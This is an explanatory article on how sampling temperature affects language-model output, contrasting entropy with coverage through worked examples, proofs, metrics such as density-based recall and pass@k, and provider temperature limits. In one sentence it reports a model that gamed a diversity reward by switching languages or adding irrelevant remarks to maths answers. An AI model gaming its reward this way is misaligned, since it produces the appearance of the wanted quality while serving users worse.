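# Sampling temperature in language models: why higher entropy does not mean better coverage

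## What temperature does to a next-token distribution

Sampling temperature is a number that controls how random a language model's output is. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece. The software draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A temperature below 1 concentrates the draw on the most probable pieces, and a temperature above 1 spreads it more evenly. The temperature can be changed without retraining the model, which is a large part of its appeal when a model's answers all sound alike.

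Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* that a higher temperature raises entropy but often fails to raise coverage, and can lower it. Entropy measures how spread out the output is, while coverage, also called recall, measures how much of the variety of real or acceptable text the output includes. The usual account, given in the *Glossary* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is that higher temperatures lead to "more creative and diverse outputs", but "diverse" could refer to either measure. The explanation for the finding starts with some short arithmetic that doesn't involve real text.

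### From logits to text

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, single characters or even bytes. Anthropic puts a Claude token at roughly 3.5 English characters. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens of thousands or more. Given the text so far, the context, the network outputs one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, as Kong and Lin (2026), in *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, lay out. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so that the total is one. If z(x) is the logit of token x, then

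Q(x) = exp(z(x)) / Σ exp(z(y)),

where the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. Only the differences between logits count here, because adding the same amount to all of them multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction alike. And since exp of a finite number is never zero, every token gets some probability, however absurd it would be in that spot.

The software draws a token from Q, appends it and runs the network again on the longer context. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. The loop never revises earlier tokens, so a bad token stays in the context for everything that follows.

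The model distribution, Q, is meant to match a target distribution, P, of the real or acceptable text that developers want the model to reproduce. P puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens after "The capital of France is", but spreads it over many after "She opened the door and saw". Nobody can write P down, so developers use training text as samples from it and fit Q to those samples by minimising the log loss (negative log-likelihood). At each position in the training text, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that Q gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

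Averaging this loss over P gives the entropy of P plus a second quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

Training cannot change the entropy of P, which is a property of the text. Verine and colleagues note that minimising the log loss is therefore the same as minimising KL(P‖Q), which reaches zero only when Q equals P.

With finite data and a finite network, Q never matches P exactly, and the log loss penalizes some errors much more than others. If P gives a token nonzero probability, the loss grows without limit as Q's probability for that token approaches zero. A token that P rules out adds no term to the loss, so putting probability on it raises the loss only by leaving less for the acceptable tokens. Suppose Q matches P except that it multiplies the probability of every acceptable token by 1 − ε and gives the remaining ε to impossible ones. The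 loss then rises by −log(1 − ε), or about 0.01 when ε is 1 percent. Training therefore pushes only weakly against this misplaced probability, and a softmax cannot reduce it to zero.

Developers of chat assistants usually train the model further after this stage, for instance on human rankings of its answers, which changes Q again. Q stands for the probabilities the finished model assigns at a temperature of 1, whatever training produced them.

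### The formula on four tokens

Temperature enters between the logits and the softmax: divide every logit by t, then apply the softmax as before. Verine and colleagues write the same operation in terms of probabilities:

Qₜ(x) = Q(x)^(1/t) / Σ Q(y)^(1/t).

Sampling at temperature t raises each probability Q(x) to the power 1/t, then rescales the results to sum to one over the vocabulary. This is equivalent to dividing the logits z by t before the softmax. To see why, write Q(x) as exp(z(x))/C, where C is the softmax sum. Raising this to the power 1/t gives exp(z(x)/t) divided by C^(1/t). That divisor is the same for every token, so it cancels in the rescaling, leaving the softmax of z/t. At t = 1 the result Qₜ is Q itself, and at any other temperature it is called the tempered distribution.

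For example, given the context "The cat slept on the", a model with a four-token vocabulary might assign logits of 4 to "sofa", 3 to "bed", 2 to "roof" and 0 to "of".

| Token | Logit | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 4 | 86.7% | 65.7% | 47.4% |
| bed | 3 | 11.7% | 24.2% | 28.7% |
| roof | 2 | 1.6% | 8.9% | 17.4% |
| of | 0 | 0.03% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Entropy (nats) | | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.19 |

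Halving the logits gives 2, 1.5, 1 and 0, and their softmax is the column for t = 2. Taking square roots of the probabilities at t = 1 and dividing each by their sum gives the same column. The square roots are 0.811, 0.492, 0.298 and 0.110, which add up to 1.710, so the first entry is 0.811 divided by 1.710, or 47.4 percent.

Dividing the formula for one token by the formula for another removes the sum and leaves a rule about odds:

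Qₜ(x) / Qₜ(y) = ( Q(x) / Q(y) )^(1/t).

At temperature t, the odds between two tokens are their odds at t = 1 raised to the power 1/t. If the odds of "sofa" against "of" are about 55 to 1 at t = 1, they are 7.4 to 1 at t = 2 and nearly 3,000 to 1 at t = 0.5. Since 1/t is positive, odds above 1 stay above 1, so the ranking of the tokens is the same at every temperature. If a model ranks a wrong token above a right one, changing the temperature won't reverse them. Two tokens with equal probability at t = 1 also stay equal, even if one is a good continuation and the other is gibberish. Any token with a nonzero probability at t = 1 keeps a nonzero probability at every finite t above 0, because a positive number raised to a finite power is never zero.

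Dividing every term in the formula by the top token's term gives each lower-ranked token a ratio below 1, raised to the power 1/t. As t approaches 0, that power grows without bound and the result approaches 0, so the top token gets all the probability. If several tokens tie for first place, they share the probability equally. At exactly t = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software typically picks the top token each time, which is called greedy decoding. As t goes to infinity, 1/t goes to 0, every term approaches 1, and the distribution approaches uniform over the vocabulary. Each token would then get 25 percent in the toy case, or 0.001 percent in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, whether or not it is grammatical in context.

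Between these extremes, a token near the top can gain probability at first and then lose it as t rises. A small rise in t increases a token's probability exactly when its log-probability under Q is below the average of log Q, taken under the current tempered distribution. That average falls as t rises, so a token that starts below it can end up above it. "Bed" rises from 24.2 percent at t = 1 to a peak of about 28.9 percent near t = 2.4, then falls towards 25 percent. "Of" rises throughout. Its share grows more than fivefold between t = 1 and t = 2, while the share of "bed" grows by about a fifth.

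### Why entropy rises

The entropy of a distribution is minus the sum, over all tokens, of each probability times its logarithm. It is zero when one token is certain and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and the maximum for four tokens is 1.39 nats. Verine and colleagues state that any temperature above 1 raises entropy and any temperature below 1 lowers it, which can be proved in a few lines of calculus.

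Write b for 1/t and L(x) for log Q(x). Let A be the logarithm of the rescaling sum, A = log Σ exp(b L(y)). Then the tempered distribution has a simple logarithm:

log Qₜ(x) = b L(x) − A.

Differentiating A with respect to b gives the mean of L under the tempered distribution; call it m. Differentiating again gives the variance of L under the same distribution; call it v. The entropy H is minus the mean of log Qₜ, so

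H = A − b m.

Now differentiate H with respect to b. The derivative of A is m, and the derivative of b m is m + b v, so the two copies of m cancel and dH/db = −b v. Since b = 1/t, its own derivative with respect to t is −1/t². Multiplying the two, with b replaced by 1/t, gives

dH/dt = v / t³.

The variance is never negative, and it is zero only when every token has the same probability, so entropy rises strictly with temperature unless the distribution is already uniform. In the toy example, the slope is 0.57 nats per unit of temperature at t = 1 and 0.15 at t = 2, so the same increase in t adds less and less entropy as the distribution approaches uniform.

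The proof covers a single step with the context held fixed. Over a whole text, temperature also changes which contexts occur, so the total entropy can fall as temperature rises. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. A has a thousand equally likely continuations, while B is almost always followed by the same one. The entropy of the whole text at t = 1 is about 6.5 nats. At t = 2 the odds of A drop from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, so B is chosen more often and the total falls to about 5.7 nats, even though no single step has become less random. This example is contrived, and Verine and colleagues write that in practice a higher temperature does increase the entropy of the generated samples.

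The tempered distribution is also special among all the ways of being random. Take any other distribution R over the vocabulary whose average of log Q is the same m. The divergence KL(R‖Qₜ) cannot be negative. Writing it out with the logarithm above gives

KL(R‖Qₜ) = −H(R) − b m + A = H(Qₜ) − H(R).

So the entropy of R is at most the entropy of Qₜ, with equality only if R is Qₜ. The average of log Q measures how probable the output is under the model. For a given value of that average, temperature sampling gives the highest possible entropy.

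Neither result depends on P. Entropy rises at a rate of v/t³, and v depends only on the model's log-probabilities and the current value of t. The maximum-entropy property compares distributions by their average log Q, which also comes only from the model. The entropies in the table would be the same if "of" were the only acceptable way to continue the sentence about the cat, or the only unacceptable one. Because the temperature formula uses only Q, the effect of a higher temperature on coverage depends on how closely Q's ranking and spacing of tokens match P.

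Training fits the model's distribution Q to the target distribution P at t = 1. If Q matched P exactly, any other temperature would move the output away from P, unless P were uniform over the whole vocabulary. Real models only approximate P, so a different t may help. Practitioners sometimes fit t on held-out data so that the model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right.

### Boltzmann machines

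The word "temperature" comes from statistical physics, in which a hot system moves among states of high and low energy while a cold one settles into the lowest. *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (1985), by David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, made influential early use of the idea in neural networks. A Boltzmann machine is a network of units that switch on and off at random. A unit's chance of being on depends on how much turning it on would lower the network's energy, divided by a temperature T. Once the network has run for long enough, the probability of any overall state is proportional to e^(−E/T), where E is the state's energy. Replacing the energy with minus the logit gives the tempered softmax. The entropy slope v/t³ is likewise a textbook result about heat capacity in different notation.

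High temperature served a different purpose in the Boltzmann machine, however. A hot Boltzmann machine reaches equilibrium quickly but only weakly favors good states, so the three researchers started the search at a high temperature and then lowered it. A language model sampling at t = 2 has no cooling phase, and each token it draws at that temperature goes into the finished text.

### What providers allow

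Companies that sell access to models decide how much of the temperature range their customers can use, and customers can't adjust the temperature at all for many of the newest models. For its older models, Anthropic accepts values from 0.0 to 1.0, with 1.0 as the default, and recommends the low end for analytical or multiple-choice questions and the high end for creative work. Because the ceiling is 1.0, users can sharpen Q but not flatten it, so choosing a higher value for creative work only keeps the distribution closer to the one training produced.

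Anthropic no longer lets developers change the temperature on its newer models. Its *Class* page, the reference for its Ruby library, marks the parameter as deprecated and states that models released after Claude Opus 4.6 accept only 1.0 and return an error for any other value. Anthropic also removed the field from its Python library, starting with version 1.0. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, along with top-p and top-k, two settings that drop low-ranked tokens before the draw. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, still accepts other values, though Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that text from such requests may lack the company's watermark.

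OpenAI's temperature limits seem to depend on reasoning, the working a model writes out before its answer. The limits are easier to find on the company's developer forum than in any one official table. A user named Martin reported there, when older models were current, that the documentation gave a maximum of 2. In a later thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a user's table shows that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but that GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature if the developer sets its reasoning effort to "none". OpenAI does not offer "none" on GPT-6 Astra, so if the same rule still applies, that model has no adjustable temperature.

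Google has restricted temperature less. In *Cant change temperature using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in AI Studio*, the user Manuel_Cojulun asked why the control no longer worked for that model and was told that this was intentional, because Google recommends the default for Gemini 3 models. The user found that API requests could still change the temperature. OpenRouter's *Parameters* page, which covers models from many companies, also lists 1.0 as the default.

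Providers also disagree about t = 0. Cohere promises that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output", while Anthropic warns that results at 0.0 are not fully deterministic. Under the formula, the output is always the same unless tokens tie for the highest probability. But real hardware can round slightly differently from one run to the next, which can be enough to change the order of two nearly tied tokens. At the other end of the scale, Cohere advises treating off-topic or nonsensical output as a sign that the temperature is too high.

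These limits affect who can try a temperature above 1. Anyone who downloads a model's weights and runs the sampling code can set t to any positive number and read the full list of probabilities, but customers of a closed model often can't do either.

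## How coverage is measured, and why entropy does not measure it

Shuffling a distribution's probabilities among the tokens leaves its entropy unchanged. Suppose the vocabulary has eight tokens, and after "The cat slept on the" the target distribution P gives "sofa", "bed", "roof" and "floor" a probability of 1/4 each. The other four tokens are wrong in this context.

| Token | Target P | Model A | Model B |
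|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 25% | 24% | 24% |
| bed | 25% | 24% | 1% |
| roof | 25% | 24% | 1% |
| floor | 25% | 24% | 1% |
| of | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| and | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| went | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| is | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.39 | 1.55 | 1.55 |

Model A picks an acceptable token 96 percent of the time, and it picks each of the four equally often. Model B picks an acceptable token 27 percent of the time, and that token is nearly always "sofa". Their entropies are identical because the two columns contain the same eight probabilities in a different order.

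A different entropy formula doesn't solve this. Shannon entropy, the usual formula, is one of the Rényi entropies, which differ in how much weight they give to rare and common items. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, repeatedly trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on its own output and found that one Rényi entropy can rise while another falls. After nine rounds, samples of 13,000 words had 24 percent fewer distinct words than before, but their collision entropy, which is higher when two randomly drawn words are less likely to match, had risen by 0.91 bits. None of the Rényi entropies reliably showed whether the model had become worse at predicting real text, so Srivastava recommends reporting a separate measure of quality alongside entropy.

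### Scores that use no reference text

Many studies measure diversity from finished outputs instead of probabilities. Three scores are common:

- Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a batch of outputs, divided by the total number of such sequences.
- Self-BLEU compares each output with the rest of the batch, using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that comes from machine translation. Lower values mean more diversity. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) gives formulas for both this and Distinct-n.
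- Embedding distance relies on a second neural network that turns each output into a vector, or embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. *DIVE* (2025) defines the score as one minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors.

P does not appear in any of these formulas, so random text can score very well. Take ten outputs of 100 words each, with every word drawn at random from a dictionary of 50,000. They contain 990 pairs of neighbouring words out of 2.5 billion possible pairs, and the chance that any pair repeats is about 1 in 5,000. Distinct-2 is therefore almost certain to be a perfect 1, while English prose scores lower every time it reuses a pair such as "of the". *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine et al., 2024) points out that a model that generates random words also gets a perfect Self-BLEU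 score. Pure gibberish may raise embedding distance less, since the second network might place all gibberish close together, but an irrelevant answer can still raise it as much as a good new idea.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes a model whose training reward included the share of its four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. On maths problems, the model often earned that reward by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. High temperatures can produce similar material without that reward. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) computed Self-BLEU on tokens instead of words because many high-temperature samples contained strings that weren't natural language and weren't always separated by spaces. Such strings rarely match anything in the other outputs, so they make the batch look more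 diverse.

The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) advises always pairing diversity scores with other criteria. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this when comparing standard sampling methods. It reports Self-BLEU and embedding distance only for settings where validity, the total probability of acceptable outputs, is at least 0.8.

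### Precision and recall by support

Measuring coverage requires a comparison with P. The simplest one uses supports, where the support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives any probability above zero. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, applied this definition to image generators:

precision = Q(Supp(P)), recall = P(Supp(Q)).

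Precision is the probability that a model output falls within the support of the target, and recall is the probability that a target output falls within the support of the model. An image generator that produces flawless but nearly identical faces has high precision and low recall.

This recall cannot help in choosing a language model's temperature, because it is always 1. A softmax never gives a token zero probability, so the support of Q contains every possible text at every temperature, as Verine and colleagues point out. Models A and B both have a recall of 1, even though B almost never produces three of the four acceptable words. Their precision differs, at 0.96 for A and 0.27 for B.

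### The density-based curve

An earlier proposal, by Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, compares how much probability P and Q give to each output. It uses a positive number λ:

recall at λ = Σ min( P(x), Q(x)/λ ),

precision at λ = Σ min( λP(x), Q(x) ) = λ × recall at λ.

The sums run over all texts x, or over all tokens for a single step. A text counts in full towards recall if the model assigns it at least λ times its target probability. Otherwise, it counts in proportion to the probability the model assigns it.

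Here is the calculation for a five-token vocabulary. P again assigns a probability of one quarter to each acceptable word. Q assigns the most probability to "sofa" and 5 percent to "of", which is not an acceptable word.

| Token | P | Q | Counted at λ = 0.5 | Counted at λ = 1 | Counted at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| bed | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
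| roof | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| floor | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| of | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall (sum) | | | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.425 |
| Precision (λ × sum) | | | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

At λ = 0.5, a word counts in full if its probability is at least half its target probability, or 0.125. "Bed" is well above that. "Roof", at 0.10, is slightly below it and contributes 0.10/0.5 = 0.20, while "floor" contributes 0.10. The sum is 0.80. "Of" contributes nothing at any λ because its target probability is zero.

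So λ sets how much probability is adequate. With a small λ, recall falls only for texts that the model produces far too rarely, and with a large λ, precision falls only for texts that the model produces far too often or that have zero probability under the target. At λ = 2, "sofa" may have a probability of up to 0.50 before the excess lowers precision. It exceeds that by 0.10, and the whole 0.05 on "of" is also lost, so precision is 0.85.

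Recall is normally read at a small λ and precision at a large one, because the other number is capped in each case. Precision cannot exceed λ when λ is below 1, so the 0.40 in the first column is out of a possible 0.50. At λ = 1, precision and recall are equal, and Sajjadi and colleagues show that their common value is one minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q. At the extremes of λ, the curve matches the definitions based on support. Recall approaches P(Supp(Q)), which is 1 here, as λ approaches 0, and precision approaches Q(Supp(P)), which is 0.95, as λ grows. In this example recall already reaches 1 at λ = 0.2, since "floor" has a fifth of its target probability. A recall figure of this kind therefore means little unless its λ is known.

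A whole curve is needed because when Q gives too much probability to "sofa" and too little to "floor", the mismatch could count as overproducing "sofa" or as neglecting "floor". Sajjadi and colleagues use λ to set how much it counts as each, and each value of λ gives one point on the model's curve. The two models with equal entropy also have different curves. At λ = 0.5, model A has a recall of 1 and model B has a recall of 0.31.

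### Validity and diversity

Where the acceptable outputs can be listed, Banayeeanzade and colleagues use a simpler pair of measures. If V is the set of valid outputs and |V| is its size, then

validity = Q(V), diversity = exp(H(Q restricted to V)) / |V|.

"Restricted to V" means discarding the invalid outputs and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. The exponential of the entropy H, measured in nats, gives the effective number of options, which is three for a distribution spread equally over three outputs. Dividing this number by |V| gives the share of the valid set that the distribution effectively uses. The definition assumes that all valid outputs are equally desirable, which suits a request for a random US state better than a request for a story.

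In the five-token case, validity is 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.95. Dividing those four probabilities by 0.95 gives a distribution with an entropy of 1.01 nats. The exponential of that entropy is about 2.75, and dividing it by 4, the number of valid tokens, gives a diversity of 0.69. Model A has a validity of 0.96 and a diversity of 1, while model B has a validity of 0.27 and a diversity of 0.40.

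This diversity differs from recall because it is computed only among valid outputs. At a single step, raising the temperature always increases it, unless the valid tokens are already equally likely. The proof that entropy rises also applies to the valid tokens alone, because the result is the same whether the temperature is applied before or after restricting the distribution to them. At an extremely high temperature and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the four acceptable words would have a diversity of nearly 1 and a validity of about 0.00004. Density-based recall at λ = 0.5 would be about 0.00008, since each word would have almost none of its target probability. This diversity therefore has to be read together with validity, whereas density-based recall already includes the loss of probability to invalid tokens.

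Both measures are exact only when the valid set is known. Banayeeanzade and colleagues ask a model for strings of random digits and compute its probability for every valid answer, of which there are exactly 1,000 when the string has three digits. Nobody can list all valid stories, so for those they have another language model judge sampled continuations.

### Nearest neighbours for stories

Researchers who have only samples of real and generated stories usually estimate the supports. Le Bronnec and colleagues adapted the method that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had used for images:

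1. Take 4,000 real texts and 4,000 model outputs.
2. Turn each text into a vector using GPT-2 Large, then compress the vectors with principal component analysis, keeping 90 percent of their variance.
3. Around each real text, draw a ball that reaches its fourth-nearest neighbour among the real texts. Together these balls approximate the support of P. Do the same with the model's outputs to approximate the support of Q.
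4. Precision is the share of model outputs that fall inside the real texts' balls. Recall is the share of real texts that fall inside the model outputs' balls.

In theory, this recall has the flaw described above. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) shows that nearest-neighbour scores correspond to the extreme ends of the density-based curve, and at the recall end the true recall of a softmax model is 1. The estimate can still respond to temperature because the sample is finite. A story with a probability of one in a trillion belongs to the support of Q, but it will almost certainly not appear in 4,000 samples and so gets no ball. The sample size and the number of neighbours therefore implicitly set how much probability is adequate, much as λ does explicitly. Using more neighbours makes the balls larger, and Le Bronnec and colleagues found that both scores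 rose towards 1 as they did this.

In a test on news articles, with world and sports news as the reference, precision and recall distinguished a collection that lacked sports from one that added business and technology. MAUVE, an older score that sums up the match between two sets of texts in one number, was almost the same for both.

Recall's most serious weakness here is its sensitivity to outliers. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* that an odd output lies far from its neighbours and so gets a very large ball, which may contain real examples it doesn't resemble. Suppose five real texts lie at positions 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a line, and two bad model outputs lie at 0 and 10. If each ball extends to the nearest other output, both balls have radius 10 and contain all five real texts, so recall is 100 percent. A very high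 temperature tends to produce scattered nonsense, so this error could hide a loss of coverage.

Naeem and colleagues propose drawing balls only around the real examples and counting how many contain at least one model output. They call this score coverage, using the word more narrowly than others in this field do. On the line above, the balls around the real texts have a radius of 1 and contain no model outputs, so the score is zero.

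That repair doesn't solve the problem. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested this score, nearest-neighbour recall and several alternatives on simple artificial cases where the right answer was clear, and every one failed many of them. One test places real and generated points on two separate spheres, one inside the other. Recall should be low, but earlier work had found that in high dimensions many scores are right or wrong depending on which sphere is larger. The tests covered artificial and table-like data, not stories, but text embeddings also have many dimensions.

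Recall also depends on the network used to embed the texts. When Le Bronnec and colleagues replaced GPT-2 Large with other networks, the correlation between the old and new recall scores ranged from 0.99 for the larger GPT-2 XL to 0.67 for RoBERTa-large. Recall had a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points when both sets of texts were redrawn, so a gap of a point or less between two settings is weak evidence of a real difference. They also used GPT-3.5 in place of human raters, which they acknowledge is not a full comparison with human judgement.

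### pass@k for code

Computer programs are easier to judge than stories, because software can run them against tests. The standard score, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled programs is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

averaged over all problems. In practice researchers draw n programs, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the chance that a random choice of k of those programs includes a correct one.

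Verine and colleagues use pass@1, the share of outputs that are correct, as precision, which is reasonable. For recall they use pass@100 minus pass@1, reasoning that the gain from extra attempts depends largely on how varied the programs are. But this difference can also rise when pass@1 falls. If a model solves a problem in half its attempts, its pass@100 is practically 1 and its "recall" is 0.50. If it succeeds in only 5 percent of attempts, its pass@100 is still 0.994 and its "recall" rises to 0.94. A model that always solves the problem scores zero, and the score is highest for a model that succeeds about once in 22 attempts.

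On MathQA-Python, a set of simple programming problems, Verine and colleagues compare a model trained with the usual log loss to one trained with a loss intended to improve recall, which they measure as pass@100 minus pass@1. Reported recall rises from 36.6 to 48.1, but pass@1 falls from 42.0 to 6.4 and pass@100 falls from 78.6 to 54.5. The second model solved fewer of the problems even with 100 attempts at each, so its higher recall is not evidence of wider coverage.

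A better comparison keeps k fixed and changes the model or the temperature. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) measures coverage by how much further training changes a model's pass@256. It reports pass@1 separately because pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions.

Pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve. *LUMOS* (2026) notes that it does not measure the diversity of the correct solutions or how probability is spread over them. For example, a model that writes the same correct program on every attempt at a problem has a perfect pass@100 on that problem.

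Pass@k with a large k has the same flaw as support-based recall, since any problem with a nonzero chance of success eventually counts as solved. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on probability questions whose test answers take only 30 different values. A model with no special training on these questions reached a perfect score when given 8,192 attempts at each. Blind guessing among 30 values would give a pass@1 of 3 percent and a pass@100 of 97 percent, which the subtraction method would report as a "recall" of 93 points. The problem is less severe for code because a working program is much harder to guess.

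Dragoi and colleagues instead propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Like λ, τ makes explicit how much probability is adequate. They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with more weight on low thresholds as k grows. For pass@100, the weighted average threshold is about 1 percent.

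## Where the added probability goes

Suppose a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and it splits 99 percent of its probability evenly among 20 acceptable tokens and the remaining 1 percent evenly among the other 99,980. At t = 2, the acceptable tokens hold only 12 percent of the probability. Each acceptable token still ranks above every unacceptable one and is about 700 times as likely, but there are about 5,000 times as many unacceptable tokens.

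The temperature formula shows why numbers start to matter. If n tokens share a total probability m equally, each has probability m/n. Raising that to the power 1/t and adding up the n results gives the weight of the whole group before rescaling:

weight = n × (m/n)^(1/t) = m^(1/t) × n^(1 − 1/t).

At t = 1 the weight is m, so the number of tokens has no effect. As t rises, the exponent on m falls towards 0 and the exponent on n rises towards 1, so in the limit a group's share depends only on how many tokens it contains. At t = 2 both exponents are 1/2, so the weight is √(mn). The acceptable tokens then have a weight of √(0.99 × 20), or 4.45, and the rest have a weight of √(0.01 × 99,980), or 31.6.

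The formula multiplies a token's probability q by q^(1/t − 1) before rescaling, and this factor is largest for the least probable tokens. At t = 2, it is 10 for a token with a probability of 1 in 100 and about 3,200 for one at 1 in 10 million. Rescaling then shrinks all the results by the same proportion. In the example, each acceptable token ends up with an eighth of its former probability. Each unacceptable token becomes 88 times as probable, but its probability is still only about nine in a million. Some mistake is therefore likely, even though each particular one is rare. The entropy of the step rises from 3.1 to 10.8 nats.

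### How few tokens are acceptable

The harm this does depends on sparsity, the fraction of the vocabulary that is acceptable at a given step. To estimate sparsity for real text, Verine and colleagues used Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as a stand-in for the target distribution. At each position in a text, they counted how many of the most probable tokens it took to reach 90 percent of the total probability. They kept the largest count from each text, took the geometric mean across texts, and compared it with the vocabulary size. They repeated this for 95 and 99 percent.

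| Dataset | 90% of the probability | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming problems) | 0.03% of the vocabulary | 0.08% | 8.08% |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 3.86% | 7.80% | 24.9% |

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the figures in the first column come to roughly 40 tokens for code and 5,000 for stories. Because the method keeps the largest count in each text, these numbers describe the least predictable position, and an ordinary position needs far fewer tokens.

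Verine and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound, partly because the stand-in model may itself assign probability to unacceptable tokens. The bound isn't strict, since an acceptable but rare word can fall outside the top 90 percent. The estimate for code also rises a hundredfold between the 95 and 99 percent columns. It's unlikely that some 10,000 different tokens are acceptable at one point in a program, so the 99 percent column probably reflects the stand-in's tail more than the target. The estimates support the claim that targets are sparse, especially for code, but they don't determine K, the number of acceptable tokens.

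Raising the temperature quickly brings in the rest of the vocabulary. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had ten models write long pieces of fiction and counted how many of the most likely tokens were needed to reach 90 percent of the probability at each step. The median was 2 tokens at t = 1 and about 90,000 at t = 2. Part of that difference may come from the text itself, because the stories written at t = 2 were already gibberish and gave the models little useful context.

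Roush and colleagues also made a measurement that avoids this problem by keeping the context fixed. They used a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, partway through a science-fiction story, after the words "It had been launched over three hundred years ago." At t = 1, the 4 most likely tokens held 90 percent of the probability. At t = 2, it took 51,845 tokens to reach 90 percent, or about 40 percent of the vocabulary. This step is not an outlier, because they chose it by a fixed rule, as the one with the median entropy among steps where the model was moderately uncertain.

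The same temperature can change one model's distribution much more than another's. For Google's Gemma-4-31B, the median was still 1 token at t = 1.5 and only 33 at t = 2, while three other models in the same comparison had medians between 28,000 and 143,000. Roush and colleagues suspect that Gemma's distribution stays peaked because its design caps the size of its logits, but they did not test the cap on its own.

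### A measured step

Counting tokens doesn't show which ones are acceptable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested this for one step in the output of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. To judge a token, they forced the model to use it next and then let it finish the text greedily. A compressed copy of the model scored the result from 1 to 10 for grammar, for sense and overall. A token counted as valid if the scores cleared a threshold of 9. After the opening word "In", for instance, forcing "cartoons" led to a story that began "In cartoons, the sky is always blue" and scored 10, while forcing "gone" led to "In gone, the clock struck thirteen", which scored 7 and failed.

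A few valid tokens have most of the probability. The rest is spread over a very long tail of valid and invalid tokens, each with a tiny probability. Raising the temperature takes probability away from the top few tokens, but much of it goes to invalid tokens, and many valid tokens in the tail remain unlikely at every temperature.

Raising the temperature makes neglected words more common, but it also makes invalid tokens in the tail more common. The formula keeps equally likely tokens equally likely at every temperature, so it can't favor the valid ones among them. If one tail token in ten is valid and all are equally likely, a tenth of the probability the tail gains goes to valid tokens and the rest goes to errors.

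The labels are approximate. On a sample of 100 texts, the scoring model agreed with human labels 81 percent of the time, so a fair number of individual tokens may be mislabeled. The completion can also make a strange token look valid or a reasonable one look invalid, although replacing the greedy completion with ten sampled ones barely changed the results. The steep front and the long tail are visible in the probabilities alone, but the evidence that a large part of the tail is invalid comes from the labels.

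### One uneven position and one noisy position

In the example that opened this section, a higher temperature could only do harm, because the model already gave all the acceptable tokens equal probability. Real models also give some acceptable tokens too little probability, and a higher temperature helps correct that error. Verine and colleagues combine the two errors in a simplified model of a whole text. At every position, K tokens are acceptable, and the target distribution gives them equal probability. The model distribution matches the target exactly except at two positions. At the uneven position, it puts all its probability on acceptable tokens but gives some of them more than others. At the noisy position, it gives the acceptable tokens equal probability but spreads a share ε of the total evenly over all the unacceptable ones.

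In this example, the vocabulary again has 100,000 tokens, 20 of which are acceptable at each position. At the uneven position, 5 favoured tokens hold 90 percent of the probability and the other 15 acceptable tokens share 10 percent. At the noisy position, 1 percent of the probability goes to unacceptable tokens. That is a mild assumption, since *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the typical total for the tail at a few percent.

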